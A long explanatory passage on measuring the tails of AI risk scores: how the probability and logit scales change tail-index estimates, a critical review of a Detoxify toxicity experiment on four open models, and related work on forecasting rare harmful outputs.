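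Few evaluators would see both signs of the tail index in data from a single model with λ = 1, because only one in 9,801 of the outputs that score above 0.01 also scores above 0.99. Both signs are easier to see when the decay is slower. With λ = 0.5, the share is one in 99, and the index's two limiting values are 2 and −2.

Comparing two models is riskier. Evaluators often set the threshold at a quantile, such as the top 5% of each model's scores. Suppose λ is 1 for both models, but the top 5% starts at 0.01 for one and at 0.5 for the other. The fits to probabilities then give tail indices of 0.86 and −0.65, as if the models had opposite kinds of tail. On the logit scale, the two models' exceedances have the same distribution, and the models differ only in where the tail starts.

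### From a bounded tail to an exponential one

The argument also works in reverse. Suppose that the scores approach 1 as a power law, so that P(score > s) is about C(1 − s)^a for s close to 1. On the probability scale, ξ is −1/a. A score with a large logit x has 1 − s = 1/(1 + e^x), which is close to e^(−x). Therefore

P(logit > x) ≈ C e^(−ax)

The logits have an exponential tail for every value of a, so their tail index ξ is 0 in the limit. This holds when the probabilities follow any beta distribution, including the uniform.

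The power law doesn't have to be exact. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (Pachebat, 2026), which uses logarithms to help generative models learn heavy-tailed data, shows that the logarithm turns any tail that behaves like a power law in the limit into an exponential-type tail with ξ = 0. If the distribution of scores near 1 follows a power law in this limiting sense, the odds have such a tail. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so its tail has ξ = 0.

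The transform moves the information in a from ξ to the scale parameter of the logits, σ = 1/a. Two models whose scores have ξ = −0.5 and ξ = −1 both have ξ = 0 on the logit scale, but their scale parameters are 0.5 and 1. Each tenfold drop in frequency takes 1.15 logits for the first model and 2.3 for the second. An evaluator who compared only the ξ of the logits would conclude that the tails are alike, so evaluators need to compare the scale parameters too.

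The result is different if the scores have an upper limit below 1. ResponseGuard's logits, for example, cannot exceed 10, so its scores cannot exceed 0.99995. The logit function is smooth around that point, so it stretches the gaps between scores just below it by nearly the same factor, and in the limit ξ is the same on both scales.

### Wave heights and their squares

Statisticians met the same difficulty in engineering. Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for Choice of Measurement Scale in Extreme Value Modeling*, analysed about 33 winters of wave measurements from the North Sea. Designers of offshore structures care about both wave height and the drag force on the structure, which is proportional to the square of the height. Either is a reasonable quantity to analyse.

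The researchers fitted the standard distribution for maxima to the highest value of each week. They then estimated the 100-year level, a standard design figure for a very rare extreme, and converted the estimate for the squared values back to metres.

| Data analysed | ξ (95% interval) | 100-year level (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Wave height | −0.12 (−0.17 to −0.06) | 14.66 m (13.63 to 16.35) |
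| Squared height | 0.11 (0.04 to 0.19) | 16.27 m (14.51 to 18.92) |

The heights seem to have a finite upper limit, while their squares seem to have none, and both results are statistically significant. These results cannot both be right, because if the heights are bounded, so are their squares. The two estimates of the 100-year level differ by 1.6 metres, and the gap widens for longer return periods.

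Wadsworth and colleagues proved how raising positive data to a power r changes the tail index ξ. If ξ is positive, a positive power multiplies it by r, and if ξ is zero or negative, it stays the same in the limit. So if heights have ξ = −0.12, their squares should too, and if the squares have ξ = 0.11, the heights should have ξ = 0.055. At least one of the estimates must therefore be far from its limit.

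The theorem also applies at finite thresholds, where the power r changes ξ by approximately a constant times r − 1, including when ξ is negative. For the weekly maxima, the researchers estimated this constant as 0.23. Squaring (r = 2) therefore gives ξ = −0.12 + 0.23 = 0.11, the value in the table.

The logit moves the upper end of the scores from 1 to infinity, which turns every ξ of −1/a into 0. A power cannot do this without making smaller scores infinite too, so by the theorem it leaves a negative ξ unchanged in the limit. For classifier scores, results on the two scales can therefore differ however high the threshold is, whereas for wave heights the difference arises because the thresholds are too low, and raising them would eventually remove it.

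### A formula for any distribution of logits

Wadsworth and colleagues note that their proof also works for other increasing transforms. The proof uses the function h(x), the probability of exceeding x divided by the density at x. The slope of h at the threshold acts as a local tail index, which describes how the scores thin out just above that point. As the threshold rises, the local index approaches the limiting ξ, if there is one.

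Applying their formula to the sigmoid gives this derived result, where p is the sigmoid of x:

local ξ of scores = local ξ of logits + h(x) × (1 − 2p)

The factor 1 − 2p is positive below a score of 0.5 and negative above it. Converting logits to probabilities therefore makes a tail look heavier at low thresholds and lighter at high ones. For exponential logits, h is constant at 1/λ and the local ξ of the logits is 0, so the scores have a local ξ of (1 − 2p)/λ. This value falls from 1/λ to −1/λ as the score rises, passing through zero at 0.5. The fit with a threshold of 0.5 gave −0.65 rather than 0 because it included higher scores, where the local ξ is negative.

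### Normal logits

If the logits are normally distributed, h(x) shrinks towards zero as x grows, so the correction vanishes in the limit. ξ is then 0 on both scales, even though probabilities cannot exceed 1. But this limit is a poor approximation at practical thresholds. The table gives the formula's results for normal logits with a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Share of outputs above threshold | Threshold as a score | Local ξ, probabilities | Local ξ, logits |
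|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15 | 0.47 | −0.20 |
| 1% | 0.41 | 0.00 | −0.13 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | −0.40 | −0.08 |
| One in a million | 0.989 | −0.43 | −0.04 |
| One in a trillion | 0.9999 | −0.30 | −0.02 |

On the probability scale, the index starts well above its limit, falls far below it, and is still at −0.30 for the highest trillionth of outputs. An evaluator who happened to use the top 1% would find a local index of almost exactly zero and could easily mistake this for agreement with the theory. On the logit scale, the index approaches its limit steadily, though it is still some way from it at the top 5%.

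Wadsworth and colleagues show that this convergence is slow for normal data in general. The error in the shape shrinks in proportion to 1/log n, where n is the number of values behind each maximum, so increasing n from a thousand to a million only halves it. Squaring the values first makes the error shrink in proportion to 1/(log n)², so the same increase in n cuts it to a quarter.

They also simulated 100,000 values from a normal distribution cut off at zero and fitted the standard model in three ways. Two of the fits missed the true extreme levels by a wide margin, and the interval from the third only just included them. Converting scores to logits therefore does not guarantee a good fit, even when the logits are normally distributed.

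### Heavy-tailed logits

Logits can also have a heavy tail themselves. Suppose that P(logit > x) falls like x^(−α), so that ξ is 1/α on the logit scale. Then h(x) is x/α, which grows without limit, and the formula becomes

local ξ of scores = (1/α) × [1 + x(1 − 2p)]

With α = 2, the local tail index of the probabilities is −2.0 at a logit threshold of 5 and −4.5 at 10, and it keeps falling as the threshold rises. The probabilities therefore have no extreme-value limit, and no threshold is high enough for a GPD to fit them. Maximum-likelihood estimation also fails because these values are below −1.

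The odds have no GPD limit either. They belong to a class that Wadsworth and colleagues call "super-heavy-tailed". The best-known example is a variable that exceeds x with probability 1/log x. Among the power transforms and the logarithm, only the logarithm produces a limit for this class. So if a classifier's raw values are heavy-tailed, fitting a GPD to its scores requires the logit or a transform that behaves like it near 1.

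### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a temperature T. This changes the tail index of the probabilities but never which class has the highest probability. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the method to a calibration test that the statistician David Cox proposed in 1958.

If the logits have an exponential tail with rate λ, dividing them by T raises the rate to Tλ. On the probability scale, the limiting values of ξ therefore shrink from 1/λ and −1/λ to 1/(Tλ) and −1/(Tλ). On the logit scale, ξ stays at 0 while the scale parameter falls from 1/λ to 1/(Tλ). This is consistent with Pachebat's proof that raising a heavy-tailed variable to a power multiplies its ξ by that power, because dividing the logits by T raises the odds to the power 1/T.

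The effect can be large for real guard models. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), a paper on making guards less sensitive to wording, reports temperatures from fits that could not go above 5.

| Guard | Fitted temperature | A limiting ξ of −1 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 0.96 | −1.04 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 1.13 | −0.88 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B and 8B | 5.0 | −0.20 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B and 9B | 5.0 | −0.20 |

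The values in the last column come from the derivation, not from measurements in the paper. For Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, the correction would move ξ from −1, where the standard error formula fails, to −0.2, where it is valid, without changing any verdicts at the 0.5 threshold.

At any finite threshold, the correction also pulls the scores towards the middle of the scale. With λ = 1 and T = 5, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.71, and the local ξ for the outputs above it changes from −0.98 to −0.09.

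Some corrections also add a constant to every logit, for instance to adjust for how common toxic text is. This doesn't change the limits of the local index, but it moves the threshold along the curve between them. With λ = 1, subtracting 4.6 from every logit moves a threshold score of 0.5 to 0.01 and raises the local index at the threshold from 0 to 0.98.

Neither correction changes ξ on the logit scale. Drees and colleagues note that adding a constant to all the data, or multiplying them by a positive constant, leaves the maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ unchanged. Two evaluators who calibrate the same classifier differently will therefore get the same ξ for the logits, provided they use the same outputs as exceedances. They can still get different values of ξ for the probabilities, even with opposite signs.

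### Estimating the transform

Wadsworth and colleagues do not recommend choosing one scale and ignoring the other. They treat the scale as unknown and estimate it from the data, using the Box–Cox family of transforms:

y = (x^r − 1) / r

With r = 1 the transform only shifts the data, with r = 2 it is equivalent to squaring, and as r approaches 0 it becomes the logarithm. Including r gives the model four parameters instead of three. Because r is strongly correlated with the others, the researchers had to rewrite the model before they could estimate it. They used Bayesian methods, which average the predictions over all plausible values of r, so the intervals for extreme levels also reflect the uncertainty about the scale.

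The method was tested on simulated data that had been squared, so the correct power r for undoing the transform was 0.5. The estimates clustered around 0.5 in two of the three versions of the data. The third, which contained only the most extreme 1% of values, gave much less information about r. The wave data were compatible with r = 1 but also with other powers. The four-parameter model gave higher and more uncertain estimates of the 100-winter and 1,000-winter levels than the standard model.

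Box–Cox transforms require positive data, and most logits in a toxicity evaluation are negative. Probabilities are positive, but no power of a probability behaves like the logit near 1. The odds, p/(1 − p), are a better starting point because they are always positive and r = 0 gives the logit. With r = −1, the transform becomes 2 − 1/p, which is almost equal to p when p is close to 1. An analyst who estimates r from the odds can therefore use the data to choose between the logit scale and one very close to the probability scale, at least for high scores. For low scores, the odds themselves are close to the probability, so r = 1 corresponds to the probability scale instead.

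This extension is a derivation, and Wadsworth and colleagues tried their method only on simulated data and wave data. It would also inherit a weakness they acknowledge, which is that the data provide less information about r as the threshold rises. If the estimate of r is very uncertain, they suggest the analyst may do better without the method. The evaluator then has to choose the scale on other grounds.

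## The Detoxify experiment: a heavy tail that vanished on the logit scale

In June 2026, Zhou tested whether the tail index ξ provides information about a language model that its mean score and worst-case average (TVaR) do not. He was motivated partly by a result about reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training. He cites a 2024 proof by Kwa and colleagues that training can raise the reward without limit when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, even with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If tail shape matters in this way, two models with the same mean and TVaR might still carry different risks.

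Zhou looked for such a pair among four open models and found none. His data also gave a clear example of scale dependence, since the toxicity scores appeared to have a heavy tail as probabilities and a light one as logits.

### The models and the classifier

The four models were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct (12B). Each model generated one completion for each of 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Zhou used the "original" version of Detoxify to score the completions without their prompts.

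Laura Hanu built Detoxify at Unitary, a content-moderation company. Her model card, *toxic bert*, describes the original version as a copy of BERT, an early Google language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia comments from Jigsaw's 2018 competition. It reached a mean AUC of 0.986 in that competition, close to the winning entry's 0.989. Hanu also warns that the copy on Hugging Face gives different results from the Detoxify library, so repeating the experiment requires the same copy.

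A high AUC on Wikipedia comments is weak evidence about the most extreme scores on other text. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) made a similar point about Perspective, warning that such classifiers work outside their training domain when they score model outputs. It also found that cutting a completion off mid-word can leave a fragment that looks like a swear word and triggers the classifier.

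### Five checks and two criteria

Zhou wrote down his rules before the main runs. A pair of models had to pass five checks before he would compare their tail indices:

1. Their means must be practically equal. The 95% confidence interval for the difference has to lie entirely within 0.10 logits of zero.
2. Their TVaRs for the worst tenth of outputs must be practically equal, with a margin of 0.20 logits.
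3. Each model needs at least 500 exceedances.
4. The generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) must fit each model's exceedances. The Anderson–Darling test, which compares the data with the fitted curve, has to give a p-value above 0.05.
5. Each estimate of ξ must be stable. Moving the threshold up or down by two percentiles may change it by less than 0.05.

A pair that passed all five would count as a discovery if the two confidence intervals for ξ did not overlap and the estimates differed by more than 0.10.

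The first two checks require evidence that the models are similar. A small sample can make even a large difference between models non-significant, so the common shortcut of treating a non-significant difference as a match is unreliable. But the checks measure similarity in logits, and two models with nearly equal mean logits can have very different mean probabilities.

To choose the number of prompts, Zhou used the standard error of ξ from Smith's theory. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ at the 5% level, each model needs about

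n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + ξ)² / Δ²

exceedances. With ξ near 0 and Δ = 0.10, this is about 1,570. A threshold at the 95th percentile leaves 1,500 of 30,000 completions, which is close enough. But with ξ near 0.9, as he found for probabilities, the formula gives about 5,700.

### From 1.21 to −0.18

The table shows Zhou's main estimates with 95% intervals. The p-values come from the Anderson–Darling test, so a value below 0.05 means the GPD does not fit.

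| Model | ξ, probabilities, 95th percentile | p-value | ξ, logits, 99th percentile | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 (0.82 to 0.99) | 0.080 | −0.004 (−0.13 to 0.11) | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 (0.89 to 1.07) | 0.020 | −0.055 (−0.23 to 0.05) | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 (0.84 to 1.02) | 0.004 | −0.099 (−0.22 to −0.01) | 0.83 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.21 (1.12 to 1.30) | 0.002 | −0.179 (−0.27 to −0.09) | 0.25 |

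On the probability scale, all four models seem to have very heavy tails, and Mistral-Nemo's estimate is above 1, which would imply an infinite mean. That is impossible for scores between 0 and 1. On the logit scale, the estimates are close to zero or slightly negative, and every fit passes.

The two halves of the table differ in threshold as well as scale, so we can't attribute the better fits to the logit alone. Within the range of thresholds Zhou had planned to examine, all four logit fits passed only at the 99th percentile. At the 95th percentile, at least one model's fit failed even on the logit scale. The 99th percentile also leaves only 300 exceedances, a fifth as many as the 95th, which makes the test less likely to detect a poor fit.

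The comparison is fairer for Mistral-Nemo, because Zhou fitted the GPD to the same top 300 scores on both scales. On the probability scale, the estimate of ξ was −1.01, with an interval from −1.20 to −0.75, and the GPD failed the goodness-of-fit test (p = 0.002). On the logit scale, the estimate was −0.18 and the GPD passed. This is good evidence that the logit scale improved the fit for this model at this threshold.

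The estimate of −1.01 is a warning sign, because a program should not search below −1. In *A modeler's guide to extreme value software*, Belzile, Dutang and colleagues (2022) tested packages for the statistics language R on simulated data and found that many did not enforce this limit and could return lower values. Zhou's estimate and the lower end of his interval suggest that his program did not enforce it either. The second decimal of the estimate has no meaning, and the figure is best read as "at the boundary".

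### Is a pile-up at 1 to blame?

Zhou attributes the odd results to scores crowding against their upper limit, and he supports this with a proposition. Suppose that no score can exceed B and that a fraction ε of outputs score exactly B. Among the outputs above a threshold u, the share that score exactly B is

ε / P(score > u)

This share approaches 1 as u approaches B. A GPD cannot represent probability concentrated at a single value. With the search limited to ξ ≥ −1, the closest fit is a uniform distribution (ξ = −1) that ends at the highest observation. The estimate should therefore approach −1 as the threshold rises.

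Zhou acknowledges that Detoxify's scores have no such lump, but argues that scores crowded just below 1 have the same effect. Among Mistral-Nemo's top 300 completions, about 42 (14%) scored above 0.9 and about 27 (9%) scored above 0.95.

The proposition predicts a value near −1, so it could account for the −1.01 but not for the readings of 0.91 to 1.21, which Zhou also cites it to explain. Most scores above the 95th percentile are probably far below 1, so the ceiling has little influence on them. The positive readings depend instead on the sigmoid's behaviour at low scores, which makes an ordinary logit tail look heavy.

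An exponential tail in the logits could produce both readings without any lump. We can check this by assuming that Mistral-Nemo's logits have such a tail, with rate λ, throughout the top 5%, positioned so that 14% of the top 1% score above 0.9. The rate then determines the share above 0.95 and the two tail indices. The table gives the results for two rates, where ξ is the value that a maximum-likelihood fit to the probabilities approaches as the sample grows.

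| | Reported | λ = 1 | λ = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 1% above 0.95 | 9% | 6.6% | 9.3% |
| ξ at the 95th percentile | 1.21 | −0.1 | 1.1 |
| ξ at the 99th percentile | −1.01 | −0.7 | −0.9 |

A rate of 1 does not reproduce the heavy-tail reading at all, because it puts the 95th percentile at a score of 0.20, where the ceiling already affects the fit. It would also make Mistral-Nemo's mean score at least 0.02, but the actual mean must have been roughly 0.007 to 0.008, since Zhou puts typical means near 0.003 and Mistral-Nemo's at 2.3 to 2.8 times the others'.

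A rate of 0.55 reproduces all three reported numbers fairly well. At that rate, the 95th percentile is a score of 0.013 and the 99th is 0.20, so the first fit mostly covers the range where the sigmoid is nearly exponential, while the second is shaped mainly by the sigmoid's upper limit of 1.

The match is rough, however. The rate of 0.55 was chosen to suit these numbers. The two shares alone imply a rate of 0.59, with a standard error of about 0.15 because they rest on only 42 and 27 completions. The exponential tail can't be exactly right either. It would have ξ = 0 in logits, but Mistral-Nemo's interval runs from −0.27 to −0.09, so its logits thin out somewhat faster than an exponential near the top.

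Zhou is right that the scores crowd together near 1. Nearly twice as many of Mistral-Nemo's completions score between 0.95 and 1 as between 0.90 and 0.95. But if the logits' decay rate is below 1, the sigmoid produces this crowding even though higher logits are steadily rarer, so the crowding is not evidence that the classifier has stopped distinguishing between outputs.

### What the highest scores mean

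Zhou quotes three of Mistral-Nemo's highest-scoring completions to show how the classifier treats very different texts alike:

| Completion | Score | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| A football fan's rant about a losing club | 0.9951 | 5.31 |
| A character in a story swearing about a live-streamed murder | 0.9956 | 5.42 |
| A quoted argument between a driver and passengers | 0.9978 | 6.12 |

The scores span less than 0.003, but the logits span 0.8. Rounding the scores to four decimals changes the highest of these logits by only about 0.02, so the classifier distinguished the three texts. The logit makes these differences large enough to affect the GPD fit.

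A higher logit doesn't necessarily mean more harm. The argument scores highest, although few readers would find it worse than the murder scene. All three completions contain strong swearing, and Detoxify responds to such words whatever the context. In a milder example from Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, the sentence "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scores 99.70%, but only 0.05% without "stupid". In logits, adding that word raises the score from −7.6 to 5.8, above both the football rant and the murder scene.

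The sexist claim that women are less intelligent than men scores only 91.41% in the same article, a logit of 2.4. Unitary warns that its models are likely to behave unexpectedly on text unlike their training data. In Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, Hanu and two colleagues write that the models are also likely to fail on unfamiliar examples of toxic language.

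The tail index of Detoxify's logits therefore describes how quickly scores become rarer as the classifier's confidence rises, which may depend heavily on how often a model swears. Neither a heavy nor a light tail would establish whether the model sometimes produces extremely harmful text. Human ratings of severity for a few hundred of the highest-scoring completions would show how closely the logits are related to severity.

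### Two effects that disappeared

Before the main experiment, Zhou ran a pilot with 2,000 prompts. He added random noise to the vectors that represent the input words in Qwen and checked whether ξ changed. ξ was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with noise at 25% of the vectors' typical size. This difference of 0.28 was well above his minimum of 0.10, and the GPD passed the Anderson–Darling test in every condition. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, so the difference shrank to 0.009.

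The pilot had only 100 exceedances per condition. By Smith's formula, the difference of 0.28 had a standard error of about 0.26, so it was not distinguishable from zero. The two confidence intervals also overlapped widely. A reader could have missed this by looking only at the point estimates and the passed fit tests, but checking the usual intervals would have revealed it, even without requiring a minimum sample size.

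The second effect is harder to dismiss. Zhou converted the scores to logits and compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds, from the 95th to the 99th percentile. At the 97th percentile, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B met every requirement except stability. Their tail indices differed by 0.139, and their intervals did not overlap. No pair did this at any other threshold.

Zhou rejected the result as "threshold-fishing" because Qwen's estimate failed the stability check. He writes that the estimate changed by more than 0.05 at both the 95th and the 99th percentile. But by his own figures, it changed by only 0.012 at the 99th, from 0.008 at the 97th percentile to −0.004, so the rejection must depend on the 95th percentile alone.

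He also argues that the result lies within Qwen's "noise envelope", because Qwen's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.168 across thresholds from the 70th percentile upwards. Most of that variation can't be sampling noise, since the standard error is only about 0.05 even at the highest threshold in this scan, which leaves 450 exceedances. The estimates probably change because the distribution has a different shape for ordinary completions than for the most toxic ones. If so, results from the 70th percentile are of little use for judging how precise the estimate is at the 97th.

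With 900 exceedances per model, the difference of 0.139 is about three standard errors. A strict correction for all 30 comparisons (six pairs at five thresholds) would leave the result borderline significant. It may well be due to chance, but it is worth testing again with new completions and a threshold fixed in advance.

### How much weight the verdict can bear

The final comparison used logits at the 99th percentile, and none of the six pairs passed. The three pairs that included Mistral-Nemo failed because its mean and TVaR were too different from the others'. Two more pairs failed the TVaR check. The tail indices of the remaining pair, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, differed by 0.095, with overlapping intervals.

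Halving the margins for means and TVaRs removed this pair too. Doubling them admitted three pairs, none of which showed a difference above 0.10.

This comparison broke two of Zhou's own rules. The 99th percentile leaves 300 exceedances per model, fewer than the 500 he required. He also required a stability check two percentiles above and below the threshold. He reports that the 99th percentile passed, but only the lower side can be tested because there is no 101st percentile.

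He also chose the 99th percentile after seeing the results. He had originally planned to use probabilities at the 95th. He discloses this and adds that no pair passes at any of the five thresholds once he applies the stability check. At the 97th percentile, however, that claim depends on the disputed rejection of Qwen's estimate.

The remaining pair is inconclusive. Its difference of 0.095 has a standard error of about 0.08, so a 95% interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.25. The data are compatible with both identical tails and a difference more than twice the minimum that Zhou wanted to detect.

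He tested his two final criteria on artificial data drawn from GPDs with known tail indices, using 80 pairs of samples for each setting. When the true difference was zero, at most 4% of pairs passed. At a true difference of 0.10, the pass rate levelled off near 46%, since about half of all estimates fall below the required 0.10 by chance. At a true difference of 0.15, 79% of pairs passed with 1,000 exceedances and 90% with 1,500.

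Zhou cites the 46% when discussing what the real comparison could have detected, but that figure applies to much larger samples. With 300 exceedances, Smith's formula implies that the estimates must differ by about 0.22 for their intervals not to overlap. A true difference of 0.10 would be detected about one time in fifteen, and a difference would have to be near 0.3 to be detected most of the time. Getting 1,000 exceedances of the 99th percentile would take 100,000 completions from each model.

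Zhou's own reading of the result is careful. He says that it shows no effect above his minimum in the one comparable pair, which is different from showing that no effect exists. He lists further limits:

- He used one dataset, four models and two ways of scoring.
- The tolerance of 0.05 in the stability check has no theoretical basis.
- The logit may not be the only or the best transform, and the GPD may suit other evaluations of language models.
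- He has not shown that his checks would let a real difference through on real data.
- Switching the scale and then the threshold pushed this result towards "no difference". In another dataset, the same reasonable-looking steps could manufacture a discovery.

The last problem applies to anyone who switches to logits after a poor fit. They can avoid it by choosing the scale and threshold on one half of the completions and testing the difference on the other half.

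### A score without a ceiling

Zhou repeated the analysis with a score that has no upper limit: the average negative log-likelihood per token of each completion under a judge model, Qwen2.5-3B, which is higher for less probable text. This time the GPD failed for every model at the 95th, 97th and 99th percentiles, with p-values of 0.02 or less. At the 95th percentile, the estimates of ξ ranged from −0.35 for Qwen to 0.13 for Mistral-Nemo.

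Something other than saturation must explain these failures. Zhou looked at some of the highest-scoring completions and found computer code, boilerplate and leftover end markers. He suggests that the tail mixes several kinds of text, each with its own distribution, so no single GPD fits. Changing the scale would not separate these kinds of text.

The score is also a poor measure of toxicity. It depends only on how improbable a text is under the judge model, so harmless computer code can score high and a predictable insult can score low. Qwen's own completions had the lowest average, 1.59 against 1.92 to 2.13 for the other models, as expected when a model scores its own text. The second experiment shows that an unlimited scale doesn't guarantee a good fit, but it doesn't independently test whether toxicity has a heavy tail.

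### Related results since June 2026

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the experiment or a direct reply to it by early December 2026. Two papers from the same year address related questions.

Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, reports that tail slopes do separate models. He asked 21 open models 10,000 factual questions and graded each answer from 0 for correct to 4 for a confident fabrication, in half-point steps. For each model he then estimated b, the slope that seismologists use to describe how quickly earthquakes become rarer as their magnitude increases:

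log₁₀(number of errors of severity m or more) = a − b × m

When other language models did the grading, 31 of the 210 pairs had similar error rates but clearly different slopes. Wang's headline figure of 85 pairs, based on human grading, is hard to reconcile with his description of the human study, which covered 519 answers from only 15 models. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, and about 35 answers per model would rarely be enough to distinguish two slopes.

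These findings are compatible with Zhou's. Wang matched models on how often they erred but let the severity of their worst errors vary, while Zhou also required equal TVaRs. They also measured different things. The formula for b describes an exponential tail, which has ξ = 0 and decays at rate b. Two models with the same ξ can have very different slopes.

Wang's results show the same sensitivity to scale and threshold. With his usual method of choosing a cutoff, larger models had flatter slopes, meaning relatively more severe errors (the rank correlation between size and b was −0.56). With a fixed cutoff of 1.5, the correlation was +0.84, so larger models had steeper slopes. When he merged the nine severity grades into seven, the ranking of models correlated only 0.43 with the original, and with five grades the correlation fell to 0.16.

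Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability that a response passes a chosen threshold, such as a certain length or amount of repetition, without using the tail index. Their program draws random prompts, keeps those that produced the most extreme responses, and generates variations on them. It repeats this with a higher threshold each time and multiplies the shares that pass at each step. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of three steps, the estimated probability is one in a thousand.

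Using this method, Eshra and colleagues found severe cases in all twelve models they tested, with as few as 200 evaluations. They caution against treating the probabilities as rates in everyday use, because the probabilities depend on how the program generates its prompts. Their repetition score lies between 0 and 1, like a toxicity probability, but the upper limit is not a problem here because the probability of passing a threshold does not depend on the scale.

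## Forecasting rare failures from transformed probabilities

A toxicity score and an elicitation probability can both be 0.001, but they measure different things. The score is a classifier's confidence that one particular text is toxic. The elicitation probability is the share of outputs that show a given behaviour, such as a harmful answer, when a model answers the same prompt many times. Anyone can check it by drawing enough samples. Classifier scores can only be checked against human labels, and only for groups of texts with similar scores.

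Developers want to know these probabilities for prompts they have not seen. A model may face a few thousand test prompts before release and billions afterwards. Very rare behaviours are hard to assess even with realistic test prompts, a limitation of OpenAI's deployment simulation that Eshra and colleagues point out. Developers can instead extrapolate from the riskiest test prompts, but the result depends on the scale used for the probabilities.

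### A straight line through ten points

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the highest elicitation probability among n deployment prompts from a smaller set of m evaluation prompts:

1. Calculate the elicitation probability p of each evaluation prompt.
2. Transform each one to ψ = −log(−log p).
3. Keep the ten highest values of ψ. For each, estimate the share of prompts that exceed it from its rank, so the third highest of 1,000 gets a share of about 0.003.
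4. Fit a straight line by least squares: log(share above ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
5. Set the share to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line amounts to assuming that ψ has an exponential tail, with ξ = 0. Jones and colleagues motivate this assumption by analogy with the scaling laws of language model training, in which the logarithm of the loss falls steadily as the logarithm of the computing power rises. They suggest that trying more prompts is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

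### The double logarithm and the logit

The transform in step 2 resembles the logit for high probabilities and differs greatly from it for low ones.

| p | Logit | −log(−log p) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^(−12) | −27.6 | −3.3 |
| 10^(−6) | −13.8 | −2.6 |
| 0.001 | −6.9 | −1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

When p is near 1, −log p is almost equal to 1 − p, so the logit and the double-log transform, −log(−log p), are both close to −log(1 − p). When p is near 0, the logit is approximately log p, so the double-log transform is approximately the negative logarithm of the logit's absolute value. The slope of the double-log transform with respect to the logit is (1 − p)/(−log p), which is about 1 at p = 0.999 but only 0.07 at p = 10^(−6).

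The ψ scale compresses small probabilities. Reducing p from 10^(−6) to 10^(−12) lowers the logit by 13.8 but lowers ψ by only 0.7, so small errors in ψ become large errors in probability. At p = 10^(−6), overestimating ψ by 0.33 makes the forecast about 50 times too high.

The scale also affects how fast a forecast rises. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^(−6), and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^(−4). The table extends a straight line through these two points on each scale.

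| Rarity of the prompt | Forecast from double-log values | Forecast from logits |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 0.0022 | 0.0099 |
| One in 100,000 | 0.017 | 0.50 |
| One in a million | 0.065 | 0.99 |

On the double-log scale, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by two thirds. On the logit scale, the same increase adds 4.6 logits, which soon takes the probability close to 1. Both lines pass through the two observed points, so choosing between them would require data from rarer prompts. Jones and colleagues did not compare the two scales.

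### Tail fit against log-normal baseline

The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts. In most tests, the behaviour was producing a fixed sentence containing a key fact, because its probability can be calculated from the model's token probabilities without sampling. They then compared forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 prompts with the values they calculated for up to 90,000 others.

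The baseline treats −log p as log-normal, which is the same as treating ψ as normal. It uses the mean and standard deviation across all the evaluation prompts. Log errors use base 10, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Tail fit | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability: average log error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Highest elicitation probability: share of underestimates | 34% | 72% |
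| Share of prompts above a threshold: average log error | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one target output: average log error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average log error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of 50, and 2.4 to a factor of 250. Yet 72% of the tail forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten. If the average error and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

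Both methods use the same transformed scale, so the transform can't explain the difference between them. The gain comes from fitting the tail instead of the bulk, and from the different tail shapes the methods assume. Results at different evaluation sizes support this. With 100 evaluation prompts, the ten highest are the top 10% of the data, and the two methods did about equally well at forecasting the worst of 10,000 prompts (log errors of 2.15 and 2.10). With 1,000 prompts, the ten highest are the top 1%, and the tail fit's error fell to 1.29 while the baseline's barely changed, at 2.03.

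The gap is widest for the share of prompts above a threshold, because a moderate error in the height of a normal tail causes a very large error in how often prompts cross a high threshold. Averaging the forecasts from many random evaluation sets halved the tail fit's error, from 0.80 to 0.38, but reduced the baseline's only from 3.66 to 3.45, so most of the baseline's error was systematic and more data would not remove it.

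Fitting only the top ten values also avoids the problem of zero counts. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained a keyword. A count of zero gives ψ = −∞, which would make the mean −∞ too, but it doesn't affect the fit if at least ten prompts have positive counts. When fewer than ten prompts did, the researchers drew 500 answers per prompt.

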